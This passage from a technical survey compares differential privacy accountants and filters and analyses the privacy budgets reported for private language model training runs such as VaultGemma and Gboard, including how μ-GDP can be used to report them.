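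Bok proves that for every order, the largest divergence under these distance limits comes from three points that form a triangle with two sides of length 2C and a third of length 2C√(2u), for some u between 0 and 1/2. The two distributions are therefore two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, and an accountant only has to search over u. For small q and moderate orders, the worst case is u = 1/2, where all three sides are equal. At high enough orders it is u = 0, where the third side disappears, leaving the one-dimensional pair for the first direction. A Rényi accountant can use different triangles for different orders, whereas a lossless accountant would need one pair of distributions that covers all orders.

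(This bound also has some slack. Three vectors of length at most C cannot all be 2C apart, so no real batch produces the equal-sided triangle.)

In the same limit as before, the total divergence at order α is λα/2, which is the divergence of a Gaussian privacy loss with variance

λ = 2ν(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)).

For σ = 2, this gives λ ≈ 2.14ν, compared with 2.92ν for the lossless accountant. The Rényi accountant loses part of this advantage in the conversion to (ε, δ), but λ is below μ² for every σ, and Bok shows that this smaller variance gives the Rényi bound a smaller δ once ε is large enough. The ratio between the two δ values keeps improving in the Rényi bound's favor as ε grows.

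### Where each bound is smaller

Bok also compared the two methods at finite settings. The results for σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ include the following values of ε:

| q | T | Rényi, Birrell and colleagues | Rényi, Bok | Lossless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 250 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.0025 | 8,000 | 2.36 | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| 0.0025 | 64,000 | 5.50 | 4.77 | 5.31 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 3.27 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
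| 0.01 | 1,000 | 4.93 | 2.44 | 2.51 |
| 0.01 | 32,000 | 23.23 | 15.83 | 18.16 |
| 0.04 | 250 | 16.66 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 0.04 | 2,000 | 46.26 | 15.22 | 17.37 |

The new bound starts to beat the lossless one between 4,000 and 8,000 steps at q = 0.0025, between 500 and 1,000 steps at q = 0.01, and at about 250 steps at q = 0.04. In short runs with small q, the conversion from Rényi divergence adds far more to ε than the combined pair does. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the largest improvement in Bok's tables is 12.8%, for q = 0.01 and 32,000 steps. The earlier Rényi bound of Birrell and colleagues agrees with Bok's to leading order in q, but its remaining terms are much larger. It never beats the lossless accountant in this table, though it comes close at q = 0.0025.

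The Rényi bound's advantage shrinks as noise increases. The lossless variance μ² is 37% above λ at σ = 2 but only 18% above it at σ = 8, where the advantage at δ = 10⁻⁶ never exceeds 4%. With too little noise, the Rényi bound is worse than the lossless method. For σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 250 steps, it gives ε = 13.77, while the lossless accountant gives 10.27. At this noise level, the Rényi divergence grows so quickly with the order that the best whole-number order is 2, and converting to (ε, δ) at that order accounts for 12.4 of the 13.77.

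Bok's result shows that a lossless accountant does not always give the smaller budget. Under Poisson sampling with add-or-remove adjacency, the setting most DP-SGD accountants assume, the lossless budget is still no larger than the Rényi one. Both methods start from the same pair of distributions there, and that pair is the best possible. For fixed-size batches under replacement adjacency, the Rényi and lossless bounds are both valid, so an engineer can compute them and report the smaller.

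The advantage may also be temporary. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that for Gaussian noise, the first direction alone gives the true privacy curve under replacement for all ε ≥ 0. If they are right, a lossless accountant could drop the combined pair, and its variance at σ = 2 would fall from 2.92ν to 1.72ν, below the Rényi figure.

### Choosing the noise along the way

Convolving privacy losses requires a schedule fixed in advance, so one cannot lower the noise because the model has stopped improving, or choose the batch size after the first epochs. A privacy filter allows such choices. It stops the run before any step that would push the total privacy loss over a fixed budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and gives a running bound on the loss so far. Rogers and colleagues introduced both in 2016. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) built filters for (ε,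 δ) pairs that match advanced composition, including its constants.

The filter for Rényi divergence is simple. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) fix an order α and a budget B, and prove that if the Rényi divergences of the steps always add up to at most B, the whole run has a divergence of at most B, even when each step's divergence depends on earlier outputs.

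Let L_t be the privacy loss of step t and r_t its Rényi bound at order α, which may depend on earlier outputs. Given any earlier outputs, the average of e^((α−1)L_t) is at most e^((α−1)r_t), so the average of e^((α−1)(L_t − r_t)) is at most 1. The product of these factors over all steps therefore also has an average of at most 1. Since the r_t never total more than B, the average of e^((α−1)L) for the total loss L is at most e^((α−1)B), the same bound as when the r_t are fixed in advance.

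The same holds for zCDP, which bounds the Rényi divergence at all orders at once. Suppose the budget is ρ = 0.5 and each step adds Gaussian noise without sampling, which uses 1/(2σ²) of the budget. 5,000 steps with σ = 100 use half the budget. If the engineer then lowers σ to 50, each step uses four times as much, and the remaining budget allows 1,250 more steps. The final guarantee is the same as for 10,000 steps at σ = 100. The engineer may base the decision to lower σ on the noisy outputs or public data, but not directly on the private records.

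Feldman and Zrnic also give each record its own privacy budget. In a Gaussian step without sampling, a record's privacy loss grows with the square of its gradient's length, so a record whose gradient is half the clipping bound uses a quarter as much budget as one at the bound. The algorithm drops each record from training once its budget runs out, so records with small gradients stay in longer. The individual privacy losses depend on private data, so the engineer cannot publish them.

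### Why whole privacy curves do not work the same way

*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a lossless filter built in the same way can exceed its budget. This filter, which the paper calls the natural filter, convolves the loss distributions of the steps taken so far and continues as long as the resulting curve stays within the budget.

A small example shows how. Suppose that the budget is ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 with δ = 0.15. An analyst first asks whether a certain record is in the data and gets an answer that is right three-quarters of the time. For the second query, the analyst can choose between two mechanisms:

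- **A weak answer**, which is right 60% of the time.
- **A rare disclosure**, which reveals the truth with certainty 15% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing.

If the analyst commits to either one in advance, the two queries together have a δ of exactly 0.15 at ε = ln 3, so the natural filter allows either choice. But an analyst who waits for the first answer can choose the weak answer after "present" and the rare disclosure after "absent". When the record is in the data, two answers of "present" then contribute 0.15 to δ, and an "absent" followed by a disclosure contributes 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The total of 0.1875 exceeds the budget.

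If the first answer is "present", the privacy loss is already at the limit, so even a weak second answer pushes it over. If the first answer is "absent", the loss is so far below the limit that only an outright disclosure can push it over. Because the mechanisms' privacy curves cross, the analyst can choose the more harmful one in each case. A Rényi filter avoids this problem because each mechanism has a single Rényi divergence at a fixed order, and the mechanism with the larger divergence is worse whatever the first answer was.

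Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate mechanisms, the natural filter respects every budget if, for any two combinations of allowed queries, one has the higher δ at every ε; if two curves cross, the filter fails for at least one budget. Gaussian steps without sampling meet the no-crossing condition, and for them an exact filter just adds up the values of 1/σ². In the zCDP example above, this filter gives the exact ε of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though the engineer changed σ midway. Queries with δ = 0 violate the condition once the filter allows three of them.

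The same failure occurs with DP-SGD steps. *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, which proves the failure independently, gives an example with q = 0.5. The first step has σ ≈ 0.77, and the run continues with either two steps at σ = 0.5, or one step at σ = 10 and one at σ = 0.1. The curves of these two continuations cross, and choosing between them after seeing the first output breaks a budget that each satisfies on its own.

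None of this affects a run whose schedule is fixed before training, even if σ and q vary within it. It also doesn't affect a run with constant settings where the engineer only decides when to stop. More copies of the same step always have a higher privacy curve than fewer copies, so the curves don't cross, and the valid budget is the one for the longest run allowed. Claiming a smaller ε because the run stopped early requires a privacy odometer.

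### How far off it can be, and what to use instead

The natural filter cannot fail without limit. For an (ε, δ) budget and up to k queries, Regehr and colleagues show that the interaction still satisfies (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differential privacy, where χ grows like

(ln k + ln(1 + 1/ε)) · ln(1/δ).

The proof requires mechanisms whose loss distribution is the same in both directions, which is not true of an unmodified sampled Gaussian step. For 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵, χ is also around 100 before constants, which is too large for a useful privacy budget. Regehr and colleagues did not try to optimise χ, and they leave open whether it has to grow with k.

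*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers releases that usually have no privacy loss but occasionally have a real one. A filter that uses the outputs can stop at the first real loss, and it can allow arbitrarily more releases than a filter that uses only the record of which mechanisms ran. But when it stops depends on the private outputs, and natural-looking stopping rules of this kind can break the privacy guarantee.

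Regehr and colleagues propose a partial fix called a residue filter, which tracks the remaining budget instead of the amount used. After each query, it sets a new remaining budget that, combined with the query just answered, fits within the old one. They work this out for budgets in μ-GDP. An ordinary GDP filter first converts an answer with a small ε₀ to a value of μ, which uses about (π/2)ε₀² of the budget μ². The residue filter composes the answer's full loss distribution with the remaining Gaussian budget and uses only about ε₀². When the queries are small and the budget is large, it allows about 57% more of them, as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

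This does not yet help with DP-SGD. For any q above zero, the smallest μ for which a sampled Gaussian step satisfies μ-GDP is 1/σ, so an ordinary GDP filter does not account for the privacy gained from sampling. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* proposes an approximate filter for sampled steps, based on a central limit theorem for adaptive runs. It gives tighter budgets than Rényi accounting when q is close to 0 or 1, which suggests that the slack in Rényi bounds comes from working with moments rather than from adaptivity. But at realistic sampling rates, the approximate filter understates the privacy loss. Rényi filters therefore remain the standard choice for engineers who adjust the noise of DP-SGD in response to results and need a guarantee.

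## Privacy budgets reported for large training runs

Google reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for VaultGemma, for each 1,024-token sequence under zero-out adjacency. It computed this budget with the PLD accountant in its differential privacy library, using the rounding method from "Connect the Dots". A lossless accountant suits this run because Google fixed the noise and training length in advance and drew batches by truncated Poisson sampling. Older accountants give a much larger ε for the same run.

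### VaultGemma under other accountants

Recalculating the budget requires the sampling rate q, which *VaultGemma* does not give. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, q is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. However, if Google set δ to one divided by the number of sequences, there were about 9.1 billion sequences and q was about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

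The table shows ε at both rates, for the published noise, number of steps and δ. These are rough calculations, not figures from Google.

| Method | ε at q = 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | ε at q = 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Rényi, sharper conversion | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Rényi, 2016 conversion | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Optimal theorem for (ε, δ) pairs | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| Basic composition | 170,000 | 205,000 |
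| Central limit formula (not a valid bound) | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The lossless ε equals the stated 2.0 when the rate q is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 9.6 billion sequences. The calculations below use that rate, at which a sequence enters about five of the 100,000 batches on average.

The two results from pairs are so large because each step alone has a large ε. Dividing δ among 100,000 steps leaves each with 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before sampling. At that δ, the exact curve for σ = 0.614 gives an ε of 11.7, which allows a probability ratio of about 120,000. Sampling cuts the ratio to about 7, an ε₀ of 2.0, so one step uses as much ε as Google states for the whole run. Advanced composition doesn't lower the total, because it never gives a smaller bound than simple addition once ε₀ is above 0.69.

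### Low noise and rare batches

For the run with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, Rényi accounting overstated ε by only a tenth. For VaultGemma it overstates ε by about 70%. The whole-number orders show why:

| Order α | T·R(α) | Remaining terms | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 6.89 | 6.90 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| 8 | 170 | 2.85 | 173 |

At order 7, the 100,000 steps contribute 0.05 to ε, and the conversion to (ε, δ) contributes the other 3.34. A higher order would reduce the conversion's contribution, but the divergence rises sharply between orders 7 and 8. The increase comes from the term q^α · exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)), which stays small only while α − 1 is below about 2σ² ln(1/q). This limit on α − 1 is about 147 for σ = 4 and q = 0.01, and 7.4 for VaultGemma.

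VaultGemma's low noise keeps the accountant at low Rényi orders, where converting to (ε, δ) adds a lot to ε. Its very small δ makes that addition larger. The tiny sampling rate makes the run's actual divergence very small but does little to reduce the addition.

At VaultGemma's settings, Rényi accounting overstates ε even after one step. The true value is about 0.2, while the best Rényi order gives about 2.8. An (ε, δ) pair would be tighter here, because applying the sampling rule to the exact Gaussian curve gives an exact result for one step. The pairs become looser than the Rényi bound only when many steps are composed.

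The central limit formula instead underestimates ε, as it did for the run with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8. Here a loss above 2 in one step typically requires a batch that contains the sequence and noise 6.4 standard deviations from its mean. A bell curve fitted to the total loss has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it assigns almost no probability to a loss that large.

### What a looser accountant would cost

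Suppose that Google had wanted to state ε = 2.0 but had used a different accountant, keeping the batch size and the number of steps. By the same rough calculations, it would have needed this much noise:

| Method | σ for ε = 2.0 | Multiple of the published noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.61 | 1 |
| Rényi | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Optimal theorem for pairs | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Basic composition | 19 | 30 |

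At these settings, ε is extremely sensitive to the noise level σ, so the large gaps in ε reflect much smaller differences in noise. Multiplying the noise by 3.5 would reduce a budget of 150,000 to 2. With σ = 0.76, the level required under Rényi accounting, the true ε would be only about 0.45.

A larger batch could offset the extra noise, since the training step divides the noise by the batch size. To restore the published ratio of noise to batch size, the batch would have to grow by about a quarter with Rényi accounting and about tenfold with the optimal composition theorem for (ε, δ) pairs. The tenfold increase is needed partly because a larger batch raises the sampling rate q, which requires more noise. Computation grows in proportion to the batch size.

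Cutting the number of steps would not work, because at σ = 0.614 the Rényi figure is already above 2 after one step. Keeping σ and the number of steps unchanged would require reducing the expected batch to about 6,000 sequences, which would make the noise in each averaged gradient nearly 90 times as large.

Gopi and colleagues equated halving ε from 2 to 1 with being able to train for four times as many epochs. This holds when ε grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of training steps. VaultGemma's ε grows far more slowly, because each extra step mainly adds one more chance of a rare, large privacy loss. At its noise level and sampling rate, ε = 1 allows roughly 700 steps and ε = 2 allows 100,000. Quadrupling the published run to 400,000 steps would raise ε only to about 2.3.

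### From noise to model quality

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse BERT models get when privacy accounting requires more noise. The models, which learn to fill in masked words, had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters.

Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. With gradients clipped to length 1, it equals σ divided by the batch size. They trained models at 18 values of this ratio, each twice the next, and also without noise. They then fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. An accountant is used only afterwards, to convert a privacy budget, dataset size, batch size and number of steps into a noise-batch ratio.

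This separation makes it possible to measure the effect of the choice of accountant without training another model. VaultGemma's ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting would have raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of a step on such a doubling grid. The optimal composition theorem for (ε, δ) pairs would have raised it to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, almost two steps.

The method assumes that batch size affects the loss only through the ratio of noise to batch size. McKenna and colleagues used real batches of 1,024 throughout and calculated the losses for larger ones. In a separate test at medium and high noise, large batches gave similar losses at the same ratio, but smaller real batches gave lower losses, and the researchers could not explain why.

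They also estimated the lowest loss attainable once more computation stops helping, for different values of ε at δ = 10⁻⁸:

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Moving down one row has about the same effect as moving two columns to the right, so having ten times as many people helps roughly as much as increasing ε sixteenfold. Using an accountant that overstates ε fourfold is therefore about as harmful as discarding two-thirds of the data. The overstatement matters less with a billion people, because the loss is already near its minimum.

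These comparisons let an engineer choose a new model size, batch size and number of steps for each privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues found that raising the privacy budget or the batch size alone brings diminishing reductions in the noise-batch ratio, while raising both together keeps lowering it. At VaultGemma's batch size, for example, moving from a true ε of 0.45 to 2.0 reduces the noise by only a fifth. A tight accountant is therefore most useful to a team that can also use larger batches.

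Private training favours small models. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 without privacy. VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, processed about 53 trillion tokens counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter. Google chose its settings using an updated version of McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws, which predicted the final loss to within 1%.

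The laws also depend on the choice of adjacency, because they set q to the batch size divided by the number of records. This uses the exact dataset size, which is private under add-or-remove adjacency. VaultGemma avoids the problem by using zero-out adjacency, under which the size is public and the analysis of Poisson sampling stays the same.

### Gboard's budgets

Google's other large private training programme is for the small language models that suggest and correct words in Gboard, its Android keyboard. The phones hold the training data. In each round of federated learning, thousands of phones compute updates to a shared model, and a server combines them.

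Training across phones rules out random sampling, the main source of VaultGemma's privacy. McMahan and Thakurta (2022) explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that the server cannot draw phones uniformly at random because they join when they are idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi. Google had deployed an algorithm that needs random sampling for a strong guarantee, and that deployment had no meaningful formal privacy budget.

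Google switched to DP-FTRL, which needs no sampling, to train language models for its phone keyboard. DP-FTRL adds noise to one round's update and subtracts some of the same noise in later rounds, so that much of it cancels in the accumulated model. Privacy comes from the noise and from limits on how many rounds one phone can join and how many rounds must pass in between. The first model trained this way, for Spanish, ran for 2,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Its privacy budget was ρ = 0.81 in zCDP. Google compared this with the ρ = 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census.

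Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, give two reasons for reporting zCDP: the Census Bureau had used it, and it converts easily to (ε, δ). It also suits DP-FTRL, because the noise in a run is jointly Gaussian and the accounting involves no sampling. The whole run therefore has the same privacy guarantee as a single query answered with Gaussian noise, and a reader who knows this can compute the whole privacy curve from ρ. For VaultGemma, ρ would be nearly useless, because zCDP does not capture the privacy gained from sampling.

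The choice of accountant makes little difference for Gboard. For a German model with ρ = 0.89, the closed-form zCDP bound gives ε ≈ 9.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and colleagues report 9.01, which matches the exact privacy curve of the Gaussian mechanism.

When a device contributes to more than one model, adding the models' ρ values before converting to (ε, δ) gives a tighter bound than converting each one first. Google trained separate German models for predicting the next word (ρ = 0.48) and for re-ranking candidate words (ρ = 0.89). For a phone that contributed to both, the values add up to 1.37, which converts to an ε of about 11.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Converting each model first and adding the pairs would give an ε of 15.4 with twice the δ.

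Later publications give budgets in both ρ and ε. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) does so for Gboard models trained with a better noise pattern called BLT, using δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) lists more than 30 Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at the same δ.

Much of the progress came from changes in participation. A Spanish model from 2023 reached ρ = 0.35, down from 0.81, mainly because phones had to wait 144 hours between contributions instead of 24. The 2023 budgets do not account for the modest amount of tuning that Google did beforehand.

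The system in Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, takes this further. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and only approved programs can decrypt it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. The program can then schedule each phone's contributions instead of waiting for the phone to become available. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, this changed the settings as follows:

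| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone can join | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Better scheduling cuts the noise by almost half at the same budget. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model then in use. Typing speed and correction rates stayed about the same.

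Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller, which is correct for ρ. Because ε grows roughly with √ρ, it falls by less than half, from about 7.5 to 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ on the exact Gaussian curve. A reader who takes "three times smaller" to refer to ε will overestimate the improvement.

The new system does not yet benefit from random sampling, because its operators can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this, either by shuffling the uploads verifiably or by fetching more than each round needs. That would lower the provable budget at the same noise, but Google would probably have to report the budget in something other than zCDP to show the improvement.

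### What one record contains

VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is lower than the best new Gboard model's 4.1, but it applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, while the Gboard guarantee covers everything a phone contributes. For a person with one phone, that is everything they contribute. VaultGemma's stated ε gives no comparable guarantee to someone whose writing fills hundreds of sequences.

Google sampled some documents into VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee. If seven identical sequences counted as one record, the general conversion for groups would give ε = 14 and a δ of about 9 × 10⁻⁴. A direct calculation using Ganesh's mixture-of-Gaussians method gives an ε of roughly 7 at the original δ, or about 3.2 for two copies. Google's packing can also split one document across several sequences, which has a similar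 effect.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends protecting whole users or larger units whenever possible. It warns that even "user" can be ambiguous. For example, if a guarantee assigns an email only to its sender, it doesn't cover what the email reveals about the recipients. The guide describes a stricter unit that attributes such a record to several people, which makes privacy harder to achieve.

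Fine-tuning runs usually protect small units and have larger budgets. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, cut into sequences of 512 tokens. Here is how that run compares with Google's:

| Run | Record protected | Accounting | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
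| VaultGemma 1B, trained from scratch, 2025 | 1,024-token sequence, zeroed out | PLD | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gboard, German re-ranking, 2023 | All data from one device, zeroed out | zCDP, ρ = 0.89 | 9.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gboard, English, 2026 | All data from one device | zCDP, ρ = 0.215 | 4.1 (converted here) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned, 2026 | 512-token sequence | PLD | 8 and 16 | n^(−1.1) |

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers all of its training data, whereas GPT-J's covers only the fine-tuning articles, because GPT-J was pretrained without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues chose articles written after pretraining ended, since any overlap with the pretraining data would have undermined the guarantee.

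Their results also give a rough idea of how much accuracy changes when ε doubles. On articles about AI, an automated check found 37.7% of the model's claims correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. If an engineer's accounting method gives ε = 16 for a run that truly satisfies ε = 8, the model would have the lower accuracy of ε = 8, but the engineer would report only the weaker guarantee of ε = 16.

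Two other recent projects use smaller values of ε. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) fine-tuned five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, at ε = 1, 5 and 10. *DP-OPD* (2026) trained DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, to imitate a model more than nine times its size, at ε = 2. Only DistilGPT-2's training uses the privacy budget, because the larger model stays fixed and is not released. An earlier method trained both models privately and had to divide the budget between them.

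All these projects set δ according to the size of their data, which also affects comparisons. With about 6,000 to 14,000 training texts, a δ of 1/(10n) is between 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 100,000 times VaultGemma's δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the 2026 Gboard model would have an ε of 2.7 instead of 4.1.

The effects are easiest to separate by changing one assumption at a time for a single run. For VaultGemma, with q = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the noise and number of steps as published, rough calculations give:

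| Change | ε |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Rényi accountant instead of PLD | 3.4 |
| Replacement adjacency instead of zero-out | 2.0 |
| δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 |
| Two sequences as one record | 3.2 |
| Seven identical sequences as one record | 7 |

Only the second row reflects a difference in accounting. Counting two sequences as one record raises ε by almost as much as that difference does, and counting seven as one raises it far more.

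The ε for replacement is surprisingly low, since the general conversion would double ε to 4. Here ε depends on the rare step in which the record is in the batch and the noise exaggerates its gradient. Such an extreme output is so unlikely without the record that it hardly matters whether the record is removed or replaced by one whose gradient points the other way. With more noise or more frequent sampling, the two adjacency rules would give noticeably different values of ε.

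## What a reported budget says about attacks, and other ways to report it

A lossless accountant computes a run's whole privacy curve, but engineers usually publish only one (ε, δ) pair from it. A reader who has only that pair must again allow for the possibility that the run leaks as much as leaky randomized response, so publishing only the pair loses much of the accountant's accuracy.

### What one pair permits

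In a membership inference attack, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker calls present, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for absent records. Applying the definition of differential privacy to each verdict gives two limits:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ and 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues test these limits on an image classifier in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. The classifier reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and q ≈ 0.33. Its developers stated ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the lossless value is about 7.4. At a false positive rate of 10%, the first limit puts the true positive rate below 170, which is no restriction because a rate cannot exceed 1. Under the second, the attacker must miss at least 0.05% of the records that are present,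 so the (ε, δ) pair allows a true positive rate of up to 99.95%, while the full curve allows at most 61%.

The same formulas give these limits for more cautious attackers:

| False positive rate | Highest TPR, full curve | Highest TPR, single pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 22% | 99.94% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 99.94% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 17% |

Each point on the (ε, δ) curve limits an attack's true positive rate at a given false positive rate, and the lowest limit applies. At a false positive rate of 10%, the useful point is (0.78, 0.395), which gives a limit of 2.18 × 0.1 + 0.395 ≈ 0.61 and so rules out the 99.95% attack. Nobody would publish a δ of 0.395, because on its own it would allow a mechanism to disclose about four records in ten outright.

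VaultGemma's published (ε, δ) pair is even less informative about ordinary attacks. If an attacker starts with even odds, ε = 2.0 allows them to guess correctly up to 88% of the time. By a rough calculation, the training run's full privacy curve lowers that limit to about 51%.

### Budgets with different δ

Values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues give the example of one Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and another with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first is more private at every δ, despite its larger reported ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε is about 5.7.

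Such mismatches are common, since the choice of δ usually depends on the size of the dataset.

### Publishing μ

Gomez and colleagues propose publishing the μ of Gaussian differential privacy instead. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the trade-off curve with a numerical accountant. This curve gives the lowest possible miss rate β for each false positive rate α, and it contains the same information as δ(ε).
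2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below the computed one everywhere.
3. Optionally, measure how far apart the two curves are.

The second step is simple because the accountant's curve consists of straight segments between a finite number of points (αᵢ, βᵢ). Two unit-variance Gaussians produce the error rates αᵢ and βᵢ when their means differ by Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The required μ is the largest of these differences, which takes microseconds to find. For the CIFAR-10 run, α = 0.10 and β = 0.39 give 1.28 + 0.28 = 1.56, and the largest value over all points is 1.57.

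For the third step, Gomez and colleagues use a measure called regret, the smallest amount Δ by which one must lower both error rates along the true curve so that it lies nowhere above the published one. The highest attainable difference between true and false positive rates, calculated from μ, is then too large by at most 2Δ. They recommend treating μ as a practically complete description when Δ is below 0.01, which keeps this error within two percentage points.

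For the CIFAR-10 run, and for a count published with Laplace noise, the regret was:

| What the engineer publishes | CIFAR-10 run | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.10% | 3.70% |
| (ε, δ) at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 21.70% | 3.42% |
| ρ of zCDP | 21.80% | 4.83% |
| All Rényi divergences | 20.80% | 3.38% |

So μ describes this training run better than ε describes Laplace noise, the textbook mechanism for a guarantee with δ = 0. Publishing no guarantee at all for the CIFAR-10 run would also give a regret of about 21.7%. This comparison slightly understates the value of the (ε, δ) pair, which does restrict attackers at very low false positive rates, because regret mostly reflects attacks with moderate error rates.

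With random batches, the μ of 1.57 holds as a bound only down to some tiny false positive rate that depends on the accountant's numerical precision. Sampling gives no protection in the extreme tail, so no μ below √T/σ, or 4.8 for this run, can hold at every false positive rate. This has no practical importance for this run, because an attack could exploit the difference only at a false positive rate far too small for anyone to observe.

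### Where μ fits and where it does not

Gomez and colleagues found that more noise and more steps improve the fit, but the sampling rate has an irregular effect. Their rule of thumb is that regret stays below 0.01 when σ is at least 2 and T is at least 400.

VaultGemma was trained with many steps but a σ of only 0.61, and no single μ fits it well. By rough calculations, a μ of 0.06 matches its curve at moderate error rates, 0.075 matches its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 0.33 is needed to cover its published pair. Publishing μ = 0.33 would give a regret of at least 5%. Readers would still learn more about ordinary attacks from it than from the pair, since it limits an attacker who starts with even odds to 57% accuracy instead of 88%.

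Gboard is an easier case because it doesn't use sampling, so μ = √(2ρ) can be calculated without numerical methods. The best English model from 2026 has μ ≈ 0.66, so an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of phones that didn't take part can correctly flag at most 27% of those that did.

μ also suits the algorithm that the US Census Bureau used to protect the 2020 census. An earlier analysis of its trade-off curve took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. Gomez and colleagues obtained μ = 2.702 in seconds on a laptop.

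Other mechanisms fit badly or not at all:

- **Randomized response** has a finite μ, but the Gaussian curve greatly overstates the danger at low false positive rates. The regret was 5.8% in one example.
- **Mechanisms with a real chance of disclosure**, such as leaky randomized response, have no finite μ. An attacker can sometimes identify a record with no risk of a false alarm, which no pair of Gaussians allows.
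- **Algorithms that test an answer's stability before publishing it** have known analyses only in terms of ε or (ε, δ), so there is no curve from which to compute μ.

In these cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy curve, alongside ε at a fixed δ.

Gomez and colleagues also answer two common objections. Some researchers believe that μ-GDP is only an approximation for long runs. That is true of the central limit formula, which can understate ε, but the new procedure starts from an accountant's upper bound. Others object that μ and Δ are just another pair of numbers. Gomez and colleagues reply that μ is a valid bound whatever Δ is, so readers can compare two values of μ without looking at Δ, whereas two values of ε mean little without their δ.

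### Choosing a value of μ

Organisations have years of experience with ε and almost none with μ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, look for values of μ that carry the same risk as familiar values of ε with δ = 0.

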